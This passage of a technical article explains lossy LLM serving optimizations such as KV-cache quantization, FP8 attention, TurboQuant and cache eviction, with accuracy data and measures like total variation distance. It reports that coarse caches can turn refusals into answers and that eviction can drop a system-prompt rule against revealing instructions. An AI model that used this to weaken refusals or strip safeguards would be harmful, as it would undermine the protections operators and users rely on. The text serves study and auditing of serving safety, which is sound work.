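# Lossy Runtime Optimizations in Language Model Serving Beyond Weight Quantization

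## What lossy serving optimizations are and how a change in output is measured

A large language model is a fixed set of learned numbers, called weights, run by a program called a serving engine. The engine has many settings, such as how precisely it stores intermediate results, how much of the earlier text it consults at each step, and how many users' requests it processes together. A model's serving configuration is all the runtime settings used when it answers users. Settings that save time or memory but also change what the model writes are called lossy serving optimizations.

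A model's original developer, which trained and released it, evaluates it under one set of settings, called the reference configuration. The operator, which runs the model for users, may be a different company with different hardware and a tighter budget. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that two engines running identical weights can produce meaningfully different output, partly because operators introduce approximations on purpose. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have performed differently across providers, in a pattern consistent with differences in prompt templates, quantization and serving software.

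### From prompt to answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The engine picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until it picks an end marker or reaches a length limit. A served model's output distribution is the set of probabilities it gives to each possible next token, and so to each possible answer. The temperature setting controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero the engine always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

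The scores depend on the earlier text through attention. *A Survey on Large Language Model Acceleration based on KV Cache Management* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. In each layer of the model, every token has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The model takes the dot product of the newest token's query with the key of each token so far. It divides the results by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key vector, to keep them in a stable range, then applies softmax to get weights that sum to one. The output is the weighted average of the value vectors. For all tokens at once, with the vectors stacked into matrices, the formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel.

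Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so its keys and values stay the same when new tokens arrive. The engine can therefore store these vectors in a KV cache and reuse them, which by itself does not change the result. For each new token, the engine computes one query, key and value, appends the key and value to the cache, and runs attention over the whole cache.

Serving a request has two phases. In prefill, the engine processes the prompt's tokens in parallel and fills the cache. In decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time, reading all the weights and the whole cache for each token. Reading the weights takes about as long for thirty requests as for one, so engines process many requests together in a batch. Batching doesn't reduce cache reads in the same way, because each request has its own cache.

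The key-value cache also grows with every token. Its size is the number of layers, times the heads per layer, times the tokens, times the combined length of a key and a value, times the bytes per number. In a model with 32 layers, 32 heads per layer, keys and values of length 128, and two bytes per number, each token takes up about half a megabyte. A 100,000-token document then needs about 52 gigabytes, well over half the memory of an 80-gigabyte data-centre GPU. Many models let several heads share keys and values, which makes the cache smaller, but it still grows with every token. Halving the cache lets an operator fit longer documents or more users on the same machine, and each decoding step reads fewer bytes.

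### Weights and runtime settings

Weight quantization, the better-known way to save memory, stores the weights in fewer bits. This produces a new file, and anyone who has it can inspect it, compare its checksum with the original's and evaluate it as a separate model. Runtime settings do not produce a new file. When Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) tested coarse caches in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, they rounded only the keys and values on their way into attention, so a checksum of the weights would have matched under every setting they tried.

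An optimization is lossless if, apart from rounding in floating-point arithmetic, it leaves the output distribution unchanged. Otherwise it is lossy. The lossy runtime optimizations differ in what they alter:

| What changes | Optimization | How |
|---|---|---|
| Stored numbers | KV-cache quantization | Keys and values take fewer bits each |
| Tokens read | Cache eviction | The engine permanently deletes some tokens' entries |
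| Tokens read | Sparse attention | Each step uses a selection of the entries, and the rest stay stored |
| Positions | Context extension | A changed position encoding lets the model accept inputs longer than those in its training |
| Acceptance of tokens | Relaxed acceptance | More of a cheaper model's proposals enter the answer |

Engines can also compute attention using fewer bits, which is similar to the optimization in the first row but changes the computation rather than the stored values.

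The last row refers to speculative decoding, in which a faster draft model proposes several tokens and the target model, the one the operator is serving, checks them in a single pass. With exact acceptance, the rule for rejecting and redrawing tokens preserves the target model's output distribution, so the method is lossless. It is a useful comparison for the other methods in the table because if answers shift under exact speculative decoding, the cause is rounding or a bug.

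### Distances, perplexity and refusals

The most direct measure of a change in output is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions: TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|. Suppose that, for the first word of an answer, the reference configuration gives "I" a probability of 0.60, "Sure" 0.30 and "Here" 0.10, while a lossy configuration gives them 0.55, 0.36 and 0.09. The absolute differences add up to 0.12, so the distance is 0.06. This is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, in this case the word "Sure". If the distance between two configurations' distributions over whole answers to a prompt is 0.06, the probability that the answer has any given yes-or-no property, such as being correct or being a refusal, differs by at most six percentage points.

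Practitioners more often report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), which is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities when P generates the text. It is convenient because the divergence between whole answers is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. However, it becomes infinite if Q gives zero probability to something P can produce. Price and colleagues note that this happens under trivial changes, such as sampling from the 20 most likely tokens instead of the 30 most likely. Total variation changes little in that case and never exceeds one.

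*Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023) proves that the total variation distance between whole sequences is at most the expected sum of the per-token distances. This is only an upper bound. To estimate the actual distance, Price and colleagues sample complete answers from one engine and compute each answer's probability under that engine (P) and under the other (Q). They then average 1 − Q/P, counting it as zero when Q is larger than P. By their formula, about 600 sampled answers put the estimate within 0.05 of the true value with 90% confidence. The method needs exact token probabilities from both engines, which not every operator returns.

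Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so lower is better. A model that gives the right token a probability of one in eight, as a geometric average, has a perplexity of 8. The model only scores existing text and generates none, and because perplexity averages over all tokens, a large change at one important token can have little effect on it. Xu and colleagues found a case in which perplexity rose by only 3% (a drop of about 0.03 in average log-probability per token) while 15.2% of a model's refusals turned into answers.

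That second number is a refusal flip rate, which Xu and colleagues call ConditionalFlip. It is the share of prompts refused under the reference configuration that the model answers under another one. If a model refuses 400 harmful prompts and a coarser cache leads it to answer 20 of them, the rate is 5%. The calculation excludes prompts that the model answered under the reference configuration, including any that it now refuses, so the rate can be well above zero while the total number of refusals stays the same. The rate is also hard to interpret when tokens are sampled randomly. If a model refuses a prompt nine times in ten, about a tenth of those refusals will become answers when the prompt is rerun under the same configuration. Greedy decoding, which Xu and colleagues used, only partly removes this problem.

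### Runs that differ with nothing changed

Floating-point numbers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The sums inside a model are less extreme, but there are far more of them.

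Sources disagree about why the order of addition varies from one run to the next. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to how the GPU schedules parallel threads. Thinking Machines objects that repeating the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU gives identical bits every time, and attributes the variation to batch size instead. How GPU routines divide a long sum among processor cores depends on how many requests share the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. *LLM-42* (2026) gives the same explanation, and the evidence seems to favour it, because routines that fix the order of addition regardless of batch size eliminate the variation.

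Thinking Machines ran the same prompt about Richard Feynman 1,000 times on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero and got 80 different 1,000-token texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With batch-invariant routines, all 1,000 outputs were identical throughout, but these routines are slower. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, they increased the time for a workload from 26 seconds to 42.

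Yuan and colleagues ran four models under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, again with greedy decoding. For one small reasoning model, the outputs diverged on over 90% of a set of mathematics problems in BF16, the 16-bit format that most operators use, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic. The model's accuracy on a competition test had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve settings. That test has only 30 problems, so each answer changes the score by over 3 points. On a larger benchmark, the standard deviation was about 1 point. They also report the probabilities at a token where two runs diverged. In one run, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The total variation distance between the two distributions, calculated from the five tokens they list, is about 0.03, even though the system used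 no lossy optimization.

Evaluators who rely on greedy decoding for repeatable results are therefore using a baseline that can change. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes this reliance in benchmarks, regression tests and automated judging. To measure how often such changes affect refusals, Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, varied only the batching on three small models and looked for changed verdicts. Automatic scoring found changes on 0.51% of the safety prompts, but when he read 63 candidate cases by hand, only 17 were real changes of behavior, which lowers the estimate to about 0.16%. Across 15 models, the rate without manual correction ranged from zero to 2.39%, with 159 flips towards refusal and 81 towards compliance. When he reran 55 suspect prompts, 22 flipped under the standard engine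 and none did with batch-invariant routines.

This workshop paper has a single author, who reviewed the cases alone, and it tested models far smaller than most commercial ones. Its rates count flips in both directions over all the test prompts, so they are not strictly refusal flip rates. They still give a rough baseline. If a lossy optimization flips a few refusals in a thousand, its effect is not clearly larger than that of a busier server.

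Price and colleagues handle the same problem for distances by estimating the distance between an engine and an independent copy of itself, which they call the self-noise floor. Averaging over repeated queries lowers the floor. When they compared two labels for the same attention routine, the estimated distance fell with the floor. When they compared two routines that implement the same formula differently, the estimate levelled off at a small positive distance that averaging did not remove, so even a change that counts as lossless may not measure as exactly zero.

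### How small differences add up over an answer

Suppose that the total variation distance between two configurations' next-token probabilities is at most 0.01 at every token, whatever text came before. To see how far apart whole answers can drift, we can use the fact that total variation distance is the smallest possible probability that two draws, one from each distribution, differ when we choose how to correlate them. A lemma in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) applies this fact to a series of independent yes-or-no draws, and the same reasoning works for tokens. We can pair the two runs so that they pick the same first token with probability at least 0.99. If they do, both runs continue from the same text, so we can pair them the same way for the second token, and for each later token for as long as the runs match.

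The two runs therefore agree for 300 tokens with probability at least 0.99³⁰⁰, about 5%, and for the first five with probability at least 0.99⁵, about 95%. The first bound guarantees very little. The second is more useful because, if the first five tokens determine whether the model refuses, its refusal rate on that prompt can shift by at most five percentage points, however differently the texts continue. Xu and colleagues cite work suggesting that safety training acts mainly on an answer's first tokens. The guarantee is weaker for a model that writes hundreds of tokens of reasoning before deciding whether to refuse, because the runs can also diverge during the reasoning.

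Both figures are upper bounds, and the change in real runs may be much smaller. In ordinary text, one token is nearly certain at most positions, and the distance there is probably far below 0.01. Shifts at different tokens can offset each other, and two texts with different wording can give the same answer, as in the example of Feynman's birthplace. The pairing is a mathematical device, since two actual runs at a positive temperature sample tokens independently and diverge even when their distributions are identical.

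This calculation does not apply to greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. The distance after that choice is therefore either zero or one at each step. A distance of 0.01 in the underlying probabilities can change the choice only where the top two tokens' probabilities are within 0.02 of each other, but there it can change the choice every time.

The most important assumption is "at every token", because people usually measure an average. Two configurations could disagree completely at three tokens of a 300-token answer and still have an average of 0.01. If one of those tokens is the first word, every refusal could become an answer.

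## How KV-cache quantization works and what it costs in accuracy

Most serving engines store the KV cache as 16-bit numbers. KV-cache quantization stores them in 8, 4 or even 2 bits. The engine still computes each new key and value at 16 bits, but rounds them before storage and discards the originals. It uses the rounded versions for every later token, so rounding errors from the prompt affect the whole answer. In a long answer, the engine also uses rounded keys and values for the model's own earlier tokens.

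### Scales, zero points and rounding

An integer of b bits can take 2ᵇ values, which is 16 for 4 bits and 256 for 8. To store a set of real numbers, the engine spreads that many evenly spaced levels over the set's range. The gap between levels is the scale, s, which Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, define as (max − min)/(2ᵇ − 1). The engine also needs a zero point, z, which is the integer that represents zero. A common choice is z = −round(min/s). Quantization turns each number x into an integer q, and dequantization turns q back into an approximation x̂:

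- q = round(x/s) + z, limited to the integers from 0 to 2ᵇ − 1
- x̂ = s(q − z)

Suppose part of a key vector is (0.1, −0.2, 0.3, 12.0) and all four numbers share one scale at 4 bits. The range is 12.2, so the scale s is 12.2/15, or about 0.81, and the zero point z is 0. Dividing by s gives 0.12, −0.25, 0.37 and 14.75, which round to 0, 0, 0 and 15. The engine restores these as 0, 0, 0 and 12.2. The three small numbers are lost because the large one makes the scale too coarse to represent them.

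With a scale of their own, the three small numbers have a range of 0.5, so s is 1/30 and z is 6. The fourth number can share a scale with other large numbers, such as the same entry in other tokens' keys. If that group ranges from 11.4 to 12.9, the gap between levels is 0.1.

| Original | Integer, one shared scale | Restored | Integer, separate scales | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0.1 |
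| −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0.3 |
| 12.0 | 15 | 12.2 | 6 | 12.0 |

The separate scales restore the numbers exactly only because these round numbers happen to fall on the levels. In general, the error can be up to about half the gap between levels. In this example, that limit is 0.017 for the small numbers and 0.05 for the large one.

One reason to expect keys to need more bits than values is that errors in the two have different effects. An error in a key changes that token's attention score, which softmax then exponentiates, so a score that is too high by 0.5 makes the token's weight before normalization too high by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65. An error in a value vector only enters a weighted average, so it matters little when the token has little weight, and errors from different tokens partly cancel.

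### Outlier channels and the choice of scale

One layer's cached keys form a table with a row for each token and a column for each position in the key vector, known as a channel. Engines differ in which parts of this table share a scale:

| Scale | Numbers that share it | Effect of one very large channel | Practical side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per tensor | The whole table | Coarser levels for every number | Simplest, and the operator can fix it in advance |
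| Per token | One row | Coarser levels for the token's other channels | The engine can quantize each token on arrival |
| Per channel | One column | No effect on other channels | The engine needs many tokens to find the range |
| Per group | A short run of numbers, such as 64 neighbouring channels | Coarser levels within its group only | More scales to store |

A 16-bit scale and a 16-bit zero point add 32 bits to each group. This is 0.25 bits per number in groups of 128 and 0.5 bits in groups of 64, so a "2-bit" cache with groups of 128 uses 2.25 bits per number.

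The choice matters because real keys look like the example above. *KVQuant* (2024) reports that keys have outlier channels, whose average magnitude is much larger than that of other channels. Values also have outliers, but milder ones. In the same paper, switching from per-token to per-channel scales for the keys lowered the perplexity of LLaMA-7B with a 3-bit KV cache by 3.82.

Some models are affected far more than others. In some layers of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the largest key entries are over 250 times the median, according to *Hurwitz Quaternion Multiplicative Quantization for KV Cache Compression* (2026). In Mistral, the other model compared, the ratio peaks at about 10. Simple 4-bit integer quantization raised Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity to 18,079 and reduced its multiple-choice accuracy to chance. The paper's own method reached a perplexity of 9.69 at 4.42 bits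 per number, but only after setting aside roughly the largest 3% of the data for separate treatment.

*KIVI* (2024) reports that the same key channels have large magnitudes from token to token, while values show no comparable pattern. Its method therefore quantizes keys per channel, which confines the error from an outlier to its own channel, and quantizes values per token.

Per-channel scales are awkward during decoding because tokens arrive one at a time, and the engine has to recompute a channel's scale if a new token falls outside its existing range. The usual solution is to hold new keys and values in a buffer until there are enough to quantize together, as *No Token Left Behind* (2024) describes. *Cache Me If You Must* (Shutova, Malinovskii et al., 2025) kept up to 128 recent tokens at full precision for every method it compared. It also left the first four tokens of the text uncompressed,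 because models often give these very high attention regardless of their meaning.

Even a per-channel scale can fail if a few tokens have values far outside the channel's usual range. *Accurate KV Cache Quantization with Outlier Tokens Tracing* (2025) found tokens in Llama-2-7B whose keys are unusually small in the outlier channels. If one token had a value of 0.3 in the channel whose other values run from 11.4 to 12.9, the gap between quantization levels would grow from 0.1 to 0.84. The paper's method finds these tokens and keeps them at full precision.

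Shutova and colleagues measured KIVI on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks. At just over 4 bits per number, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 48.13 to 47.57, and the 70B version's fell from 52.92 to 52.88. At 2.25 bits the 70B model still scored 52.45. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 46.82 to 33.40 at 4 bits, although its perplexity rose only from 6.13 to 6.14. The two measurements are not strictly comparable, because perplexity was measured on the base model with 8,192-token texts, and LongBench on the instruction-tuned version with inputs of up to 131,000 tokens. Still, an operator who checked only perplexity would have missed the loss. Rounding may not be the only cause, because KIVI's LongBench score for Qwen was almost the same at 2, 3 and 4 bits. Shutova and colleagues were also testing KIVI as a rival to their own method, with which Qwen scored 46.77.

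### Eight-bit floating point

The 8-bit option that large operators are most likely to meet is FP8, which uses floating-point numbers instead of evenly spaced integers. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its rough size and a fraction that gives its digits. Because each number carries its own exponent, the levels are close together near zero and far apart for large numbers. FP8 comes in two forms, named after the number of exponent bits and fraction bits (the latter also called mantissa bits):

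| | e4m3 | e5m2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent and fraction bits | 4 and 3 | 5 and 2 |
| Largest number | 448 | 57,344 |
| Largest relative rounding error, except very close to zero | About 6% | About 11% |
| 0.1 becomes | 0.1016 | 0.0938 |
| −0.2 becomes | −0.2031 | −0.1875 |
| 0.3 becomes | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |
| 12.0 becomes | 12.0 | 12.0 |

Both FP8 formats keep the three small numbers from the earlier example even though they share a vector with 12.0, so a single scale for a whole tensor is often enough. Rounding errors are larger for large values. Between 256 and 448, neighbouring levels are 32 apart in e4m3 and 64 apart in e5m2, so a key entry of that size can be wrong by up to 16 or 32, respectively. That error may be more than all the ordinary channels contribute to the attention score.

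### Rotating vectors before rounding

TurboQuant instead spreads outliers over the whole vector. It multiplies each key by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates the vector without changing its length. If the engine rotates the queries by the same matrix, the attention scores stay the same apart from floating-point rounding, because (Rq)·(Rk) = q·k. The rotation makes the vector easier to quantize. In a vector with 128 entries, a single entry of 12 adds about 12/√128, or 1.06, to the size of every entry after rotation. If the other entries are small, the range shrinks from about 12 to about 3, and the gaps between quantization levels shrink with it.

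Chakrabarti, Limpus and colleagues (2026), in *Productionizing TurboQuant on AMD GPUs for KV-Cache-Bound LLM Inference*, describe the original algorithm in four steps:

1. Rotate the vector by a random orthogonal matrix.
2. Divide it by its length and store the length as the token's scale.
3. Replace each entry with the nearest value in a small fixed list, or codebook. After rotation the entries follow a nearly bell-shaped distribution, so the same list works for every vector.
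4. Take the remaining error, project it with another matrix and store one sign bit per entry as a correction.

The version they recommend for production omits the fourth step, because Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit keys and values scored 73.6% without the correction and lower with every version of it that they applied to keys. It rotates only the keys and rounds the values on an evenly spaced grid, since values lost little accuracy at 4 bits either way. It replaces the random matrix with the Walsh–Hadamard transform, a fixed pattern of additions and subtractions that runs faster. In models where every layer attends to the full text, it also leaves the first and last layers unquantized, because these are the most sensitive. The name "TurboQuant" alone therefore gives little information about the precision of a particular layer's keys or values.

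### What the serving engines offer

vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, offers both forms of FP8 and four TurboQuant variants. SGLang, another open-source engine, also has both forms of FP8. llama.cpp, which many people use to run models on their own computers, lets the user choose separate formats for keys and values. The choices include 8-bit and 4-bit integers in which each block of 32 numbers shares a scale, which corresponds to a per-group scale within a token. Chakrabarti and colleagues also cite a community project, TurboQuant+, that brings TurboQuant to llama.cpp. KIVI's per-channel keys are not among the options in either of the vLLM studies described below.

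### FP8 in vLLM

In vLLM, the setting `--kv-cache-dtype fp8` stores the KV cache in FP8. It also runs the attention arithmetic in FP8, including both the multiplication of queries by keys and the multiplication of attention weights by values, as Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues explain in *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*. Any change in accuracy can therefore come from the storage or the arithmetic.

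Kübler and colleagues at Amazon Web Services and Red Hat tested the e4m3 form with the scale fixed at 1.0 for every tensor. They consider this the worst case because an operator can instead calibrate the scale on sample data. They tested long inputs with MRCR, which measures retrieval of the right passage from a long conversation. They tested long answers with four reasoning benchmarks: AIME25 and MATH500 (mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and LiveCodeBench (programming). They sampled at the temperatures the models' developers suggest and averaged each score over five or ten runs.

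| Model | Test | Result with FP8 cache and attention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Retrieval, up to 128,000 tokens | 97–98% of the baseline score |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Retrieval, up to 256,000 tokens | 94–98% of the baseline score |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Retrieval, up to 1 million tokens | All of the baseline score |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Reasoning | A loss of at most 1–2 points |
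| Qwen3.5-27B | Reasoning | A loss of at most 0.7 points |

Each range in the retrieval rows covers two versions of the model, one with 16-bit weights and one with FP8 weights. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, the 94% is for the 16-bit version; it was about 93% on Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs. Another model, Kimi-K2.5, scored slightly lower with FP8 at every input length. The drop was within the margin of error but so consistent that Kübler and colleagues recommend calibration in such cases.

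These losses are small, and the savings are large enough to explain why the same team now considers FP8 a sensible default for many long-context deployments. FP8 halves the cache's memory use, and on an H100 GPU running Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the extra time that each cached token adds to a decoding step to 54% of its former value. However, an average score can stay the same while some answers improve and others get worse, and the study did not count refusals.

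### The Hopper accumulation fault

The results above come from a repaired version of the software. In earlier tests on Hopper GPUs, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, Kübler and colleagues asked the model to find a single fact in a 128,000-token text. It succeeded 91% of the time with the BF16 cache and 13% with the FP8 cache.

The cause was the arithmetic, not the stored numbers. The last step of attention, the weighted average of the value vectors, needed sums of about 128,000 terms for this text. According to Nvidia's documentation, the Hopper circuits that multiply FP8 matrices keep the running total in 32-bit precision, but in practice they lose some of that precision. The loss hardly matters in a short sum, but the errors become severe over 100,000 terms or more. DeepSeek-V3's developers had run into the same problem during training.

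The repair, called two-level accumulation, regularly moves the partial sum into a true 32-bit register, which keeps each run of imprecise additions short. This restored accuracy to 89%. Blackwell GPUs don't need the repair. On Hopper, it slows prefill, especially in models with large attention heads. For gemma-4-E2B, a small Google model, the part of prefill time that grows with the square of the prompt length was about 1.6 times as large with FP8 as with BF16. Operators can turn the repair off to regain the speed, though Kübler and colleagues advise extensive accuracy testing first.

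vLLM had offered the FP8 setting for some time before these tests. Two operators could have served the same weights with the same cache setting and scored 13% and 89% on the same task, depending on their software version and whether the repair was on. A benchmark with short texts would probably have missed the difference, because the fault grows with text length.

### Three and four bits in vLLM

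In May 2026, Kurtić, Goin and Marques tested whether vLLM could store the KV cache in fewer than 8 bits per value in *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*. They ran the same five tests on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the two Qwen3-30B models and MiniMax-M2.7, which has over 200 billion parameters. TurboQuant in vLLM compresses only the stored cache. The engine converts the values back to BF16 before computing attention, so these results, unlike the FP8 ones, reflect only the error from compressing the cache.

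In the table below, the retrieval score is an average over input lengths of up to 256,000 tokens. The reasoning column compares each setting with the BF16 cache.

| Setting | Bits for keys and values | Retrieval, Qwen3-30B-Instruct | Reasoning, Qwen3-30B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 and 16 | 45.8 | Baseline |
| FP8 | 8 and 8 | 43.1 | Over 98% of the baseline |
| k8v4 | 8 and 4 | 43.0 | Over 98% of the baseline |
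| 4bit-nc | 4 and 4 | 42.3 | 96% of the baseline |
| k3v4-nc | 3 and 4 | 33.5 | Drops of about 20 points on hard tests |
| 3bit-nc | 3 and 3 | 31.2 | Drops of about 20 points on hard tests |

With 8-bit keys and 4-bit values, accuracy was close to the baseline. With 4 bits for both, models lost 1 to 4 points on most tests. Large drops began with 3-bit keys and were worst on AIME25 and LiveCodeBench, while accuracy on the easier MATH500 fell by only about 4 points. MiniMax-M2.7 lost less than the other models, but still up to 8 points on the hard tests. Retrieval losses occurred mostly on the longest inputs, from 128,000 tokens upwards.

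The table also supports the view that keys are more sensitive than values. Going from 4-bit to 3-bit keys lowered the retrieval score by 8.8 points, and doing the same to the values lowered it by another 2.3. The 2.3-point drop may be noise, since on Llama-3.3-70B the setting with 3 bits for both scored slightly higher than the one with 4-bit values. Chakrabarti and colleagues also found keys more sensitive in tests on other models.

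The loss in accuracy depends on more than the number of bits. Liu and colleagues tested several reasoning models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 by training smaller Qwen and Llama models on its output. With the better of two quantization methods, a 3-bit cache reduced the average score over five benchmarks by 1.9 points for the 14B model and 2.2 points for the 32B model. At 4 bits, neither lost more than a tenth of a point. But QwQ-32B, a model trained with reinforcement learning, lost 16.7 points at 3 bits on a set of 120 AIME problems. Part of the gap between the small average losses and the 20-point drops comes from averaging hard tests with easy ones, and part may come from the quantization method and the model.

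Operators have less reason to use TurboQuant than its memory savings suggest. The 4-bit variant fits up to 3.4 times as much text in the same memory, but in Kurtić and colleagues' tests every variant reduced throughput to 66–80% of BF16's. That may be a limit of the code they tested, since Chakrabarti and colleagues reached 95% of BF16's throughput with routines written for AMD GPUs. When memory is very short, compression can shorten the wait for a response. During a burst of requests to Llama-3.3-70B, the 99th-percentile wait for the first word was about 17 seconds with the BF16 cache, under 3.5 seconds with TurboQuant, and about 1.3 seconds with FP8.

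### A 7B reasoning model that failed under FP8

Accuracy fell sharply with an FP8 cache in one study that predates the more favorable vLLM results. *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (Li, Wu and colleagues, October 2025) tested both forms of FP8 in vLLM on DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models. On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, the 7B model scored between 79% and 85% with an ordinary cache. With an e4m3 cache and a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, it scored 9.33%, and with e5m2 it scored 2.67%. On the harder tests its accuracy was below 5% in every case.

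The model's total output on GSM8K also rose, from about 130,000 tokens to 844,000 under e4m3 and just over a million under e5m2. With 100 problems run three times each, the e5m2 total averages about 3,400 tokens per answer, so most of those answers probably reached the token limit before finishing.

The 14B model was almost unaffected, scoring 82% to 87% on GSM8K with FP8 and 85% to 88% without it. Li and colleagues write that the 32B model also lost little accuracy, but they give no table for it. They call the 7B result surprising and leave its cause to future work.

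The Hopper fault does not explain this result, because Li and colleagues used RTX 4090, A6000 and A100 GPUs, none of which are Hopper GPUs. Their texts were also far shorter than 100,000 tokens. Model size alone is a weak explanation too, since many models of about 7 billion parameters tolerate coarser cache quantization than this.

A more likely cause is the base model. According to Li and colleagues, DeepSeek made the 7B version from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the 14B and 32B versions from the general Qwen2.5 models of those sizes. Liu and colleagues examined the same distilled 7B model and traced extreme outlier channels in its keys to the bias terms, which are fixed numbers that Qwen models add to every key. Some of these biases are huge in the original 1.5B and 7B models, and the distilled versions kept them. The largest is 402 in the 1.5B model; Liu and colleagues do not give the largest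 value for the 7B model.

Liu and colleagues' accuracy results fit this explanation. QuaRot rotates vectors before rounding and uses a scale per token. Using it to quantize the cache to 4 bits cut the 7B model's average score from 63.3 to 6.3, while the 14B model lost less than one point. The 7B model scored 61.6 when they instead quantized the keys per channel and before adding the bias, which kept the huge constants out of the rounding.

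These tests used integers, so applying the explanation to FP8 is an inference, though the arithmetic is consistent with it. If some of the 7B model's key entries are in the hundreds, e4m3 rounds them in steps of 32 and e5m2 in steps of 64, and e5m2 did do worse. Entries above e4m3's limit of 448 can't be the main problem, because e5m2 can represent them. An 8-bit integer grid from −400 to 400 has steps of only about 3. When Liu and colleagues used 8-bit integers for the weights, intermediate results and cache together, the 7B model lost 1.3 points with one method and none with another.

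However, when they quantized the 7B model's keys per channel after adding the bias, the average score was 7.5 at 4 bits and 46.8 at 3 bits. Outliers alone should not make a finer grid worse than a coarser one, so that setup may have had some other problem. Li and colleagues' result may also depend on something in the early version of vLLM they used, 0.8.1. Kübler and colleagues' favourable results do not settle the question, because they tested no Qwen2.5 models. A direct test would be to keep the 7B model's outlier channels at 16 bits, store the rest of its cache in FP8 and rerun GSM8K.

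## Dropping tokens from the KV cache

Quantization keeps an entry for every token but stores it more coarsely. Cache eviction leaves the surviving entries at full precision and deletes the others. The rule for choosing what to delete is an eviction policy, and most policies follow the same outline:

1. Give every cached token a score, separately for each layer and often for each attention head.
2. Set a budget, such as 1,024 tokens or 30% of the prompt.
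3. Keep the highest-scoring tokens up to the budget and delete the keys and values of the rest.

Dropping a token from the KV cache deletes it permanently, whereas sparse attention skips tokens but keeps them stored. An engine can evict tokens once, after prefill, when the whole prompt is available. It can also evict repeatedly during decoding to stop the cache from growing, but then it has to choose which tokens to drop before the text that follows is available. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (Chen, Geh and colleagues, 2025) calls the first approach offline compression and the second online compression.

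If the engine deletes tokens after a full prefill, the cache still holds some information about them. The engine has already computed the surviving tokens' keys and values from the whole prompt, including the deleted text.

### StreamingLLM, H2O and SnapKV

StreamingLLM chooses which tokens to keep by position alone. It keeps the first few tokens, usually four, and a window of the most recent ones, and deletes everything in between. It keeps the first tokens, called attention sinks, because they always receive high attention.

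H2O, short for Heavy-Hitter Oracle, scores each token by adding up the attention weights it has received from later tokens. It keeps the tokens with the largest totals, together with a window of recent ones. A plain total favours early tokens, because more tokens have had a chance to attend to them. The offline version that Chen, Geh and colleagues tested therefore divides each total by the number of tokens that could have contributed to it.

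SnapKV uses the last few dozen tokens of the prompt as an observation window and scores each earlier token by how much attention it receives from the window. Each attention head keeps the window and the highest-scoring earlier tokens. A prompt often ends with the user's question, so these tokens are a reasonable guess at what the model will need to answer it.

Suppose a 1,000-token prompt consists of a 50-token rule against revealing the instructions, 150 tokens on how to answer, a 740-token document and a 60-token question, and the cache budget is 300 tokens. StreamingLLM keeps the first four tokens of the rule, the last 236 tokens of the document and the question. SnapKV with a 60-token window keeps the question and the 240 earlier tokens that it attends to most. H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention so far. If the question is about the document, the model probably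 attends little to the rule, and all three policies may drop most of it.

Standard serving software makes some of these policies awkward to run. NVIDIA's *KV Cache Compression and Its Infra Problems* describes two obstacles. First, FlashAttention, a widely used attention routine, never writes the attention scores to GPU memory, so policies like H2O and SnapKV can't read the scores they need. Second, engines with paged attention store the cache in blocks and free a block only when it is empty. If a block holds 16 tokens and the engine keeps a random 30% of all tokens, only 0.7¹⁶ of the blocks, or about 0.3%, become empty. The operator has then changed the model's behavior but saved almost no memory. StreamingLLM largely avoids both problems because it needs no scores and deletes one continuous stretch of text.

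### The attention-mass bound

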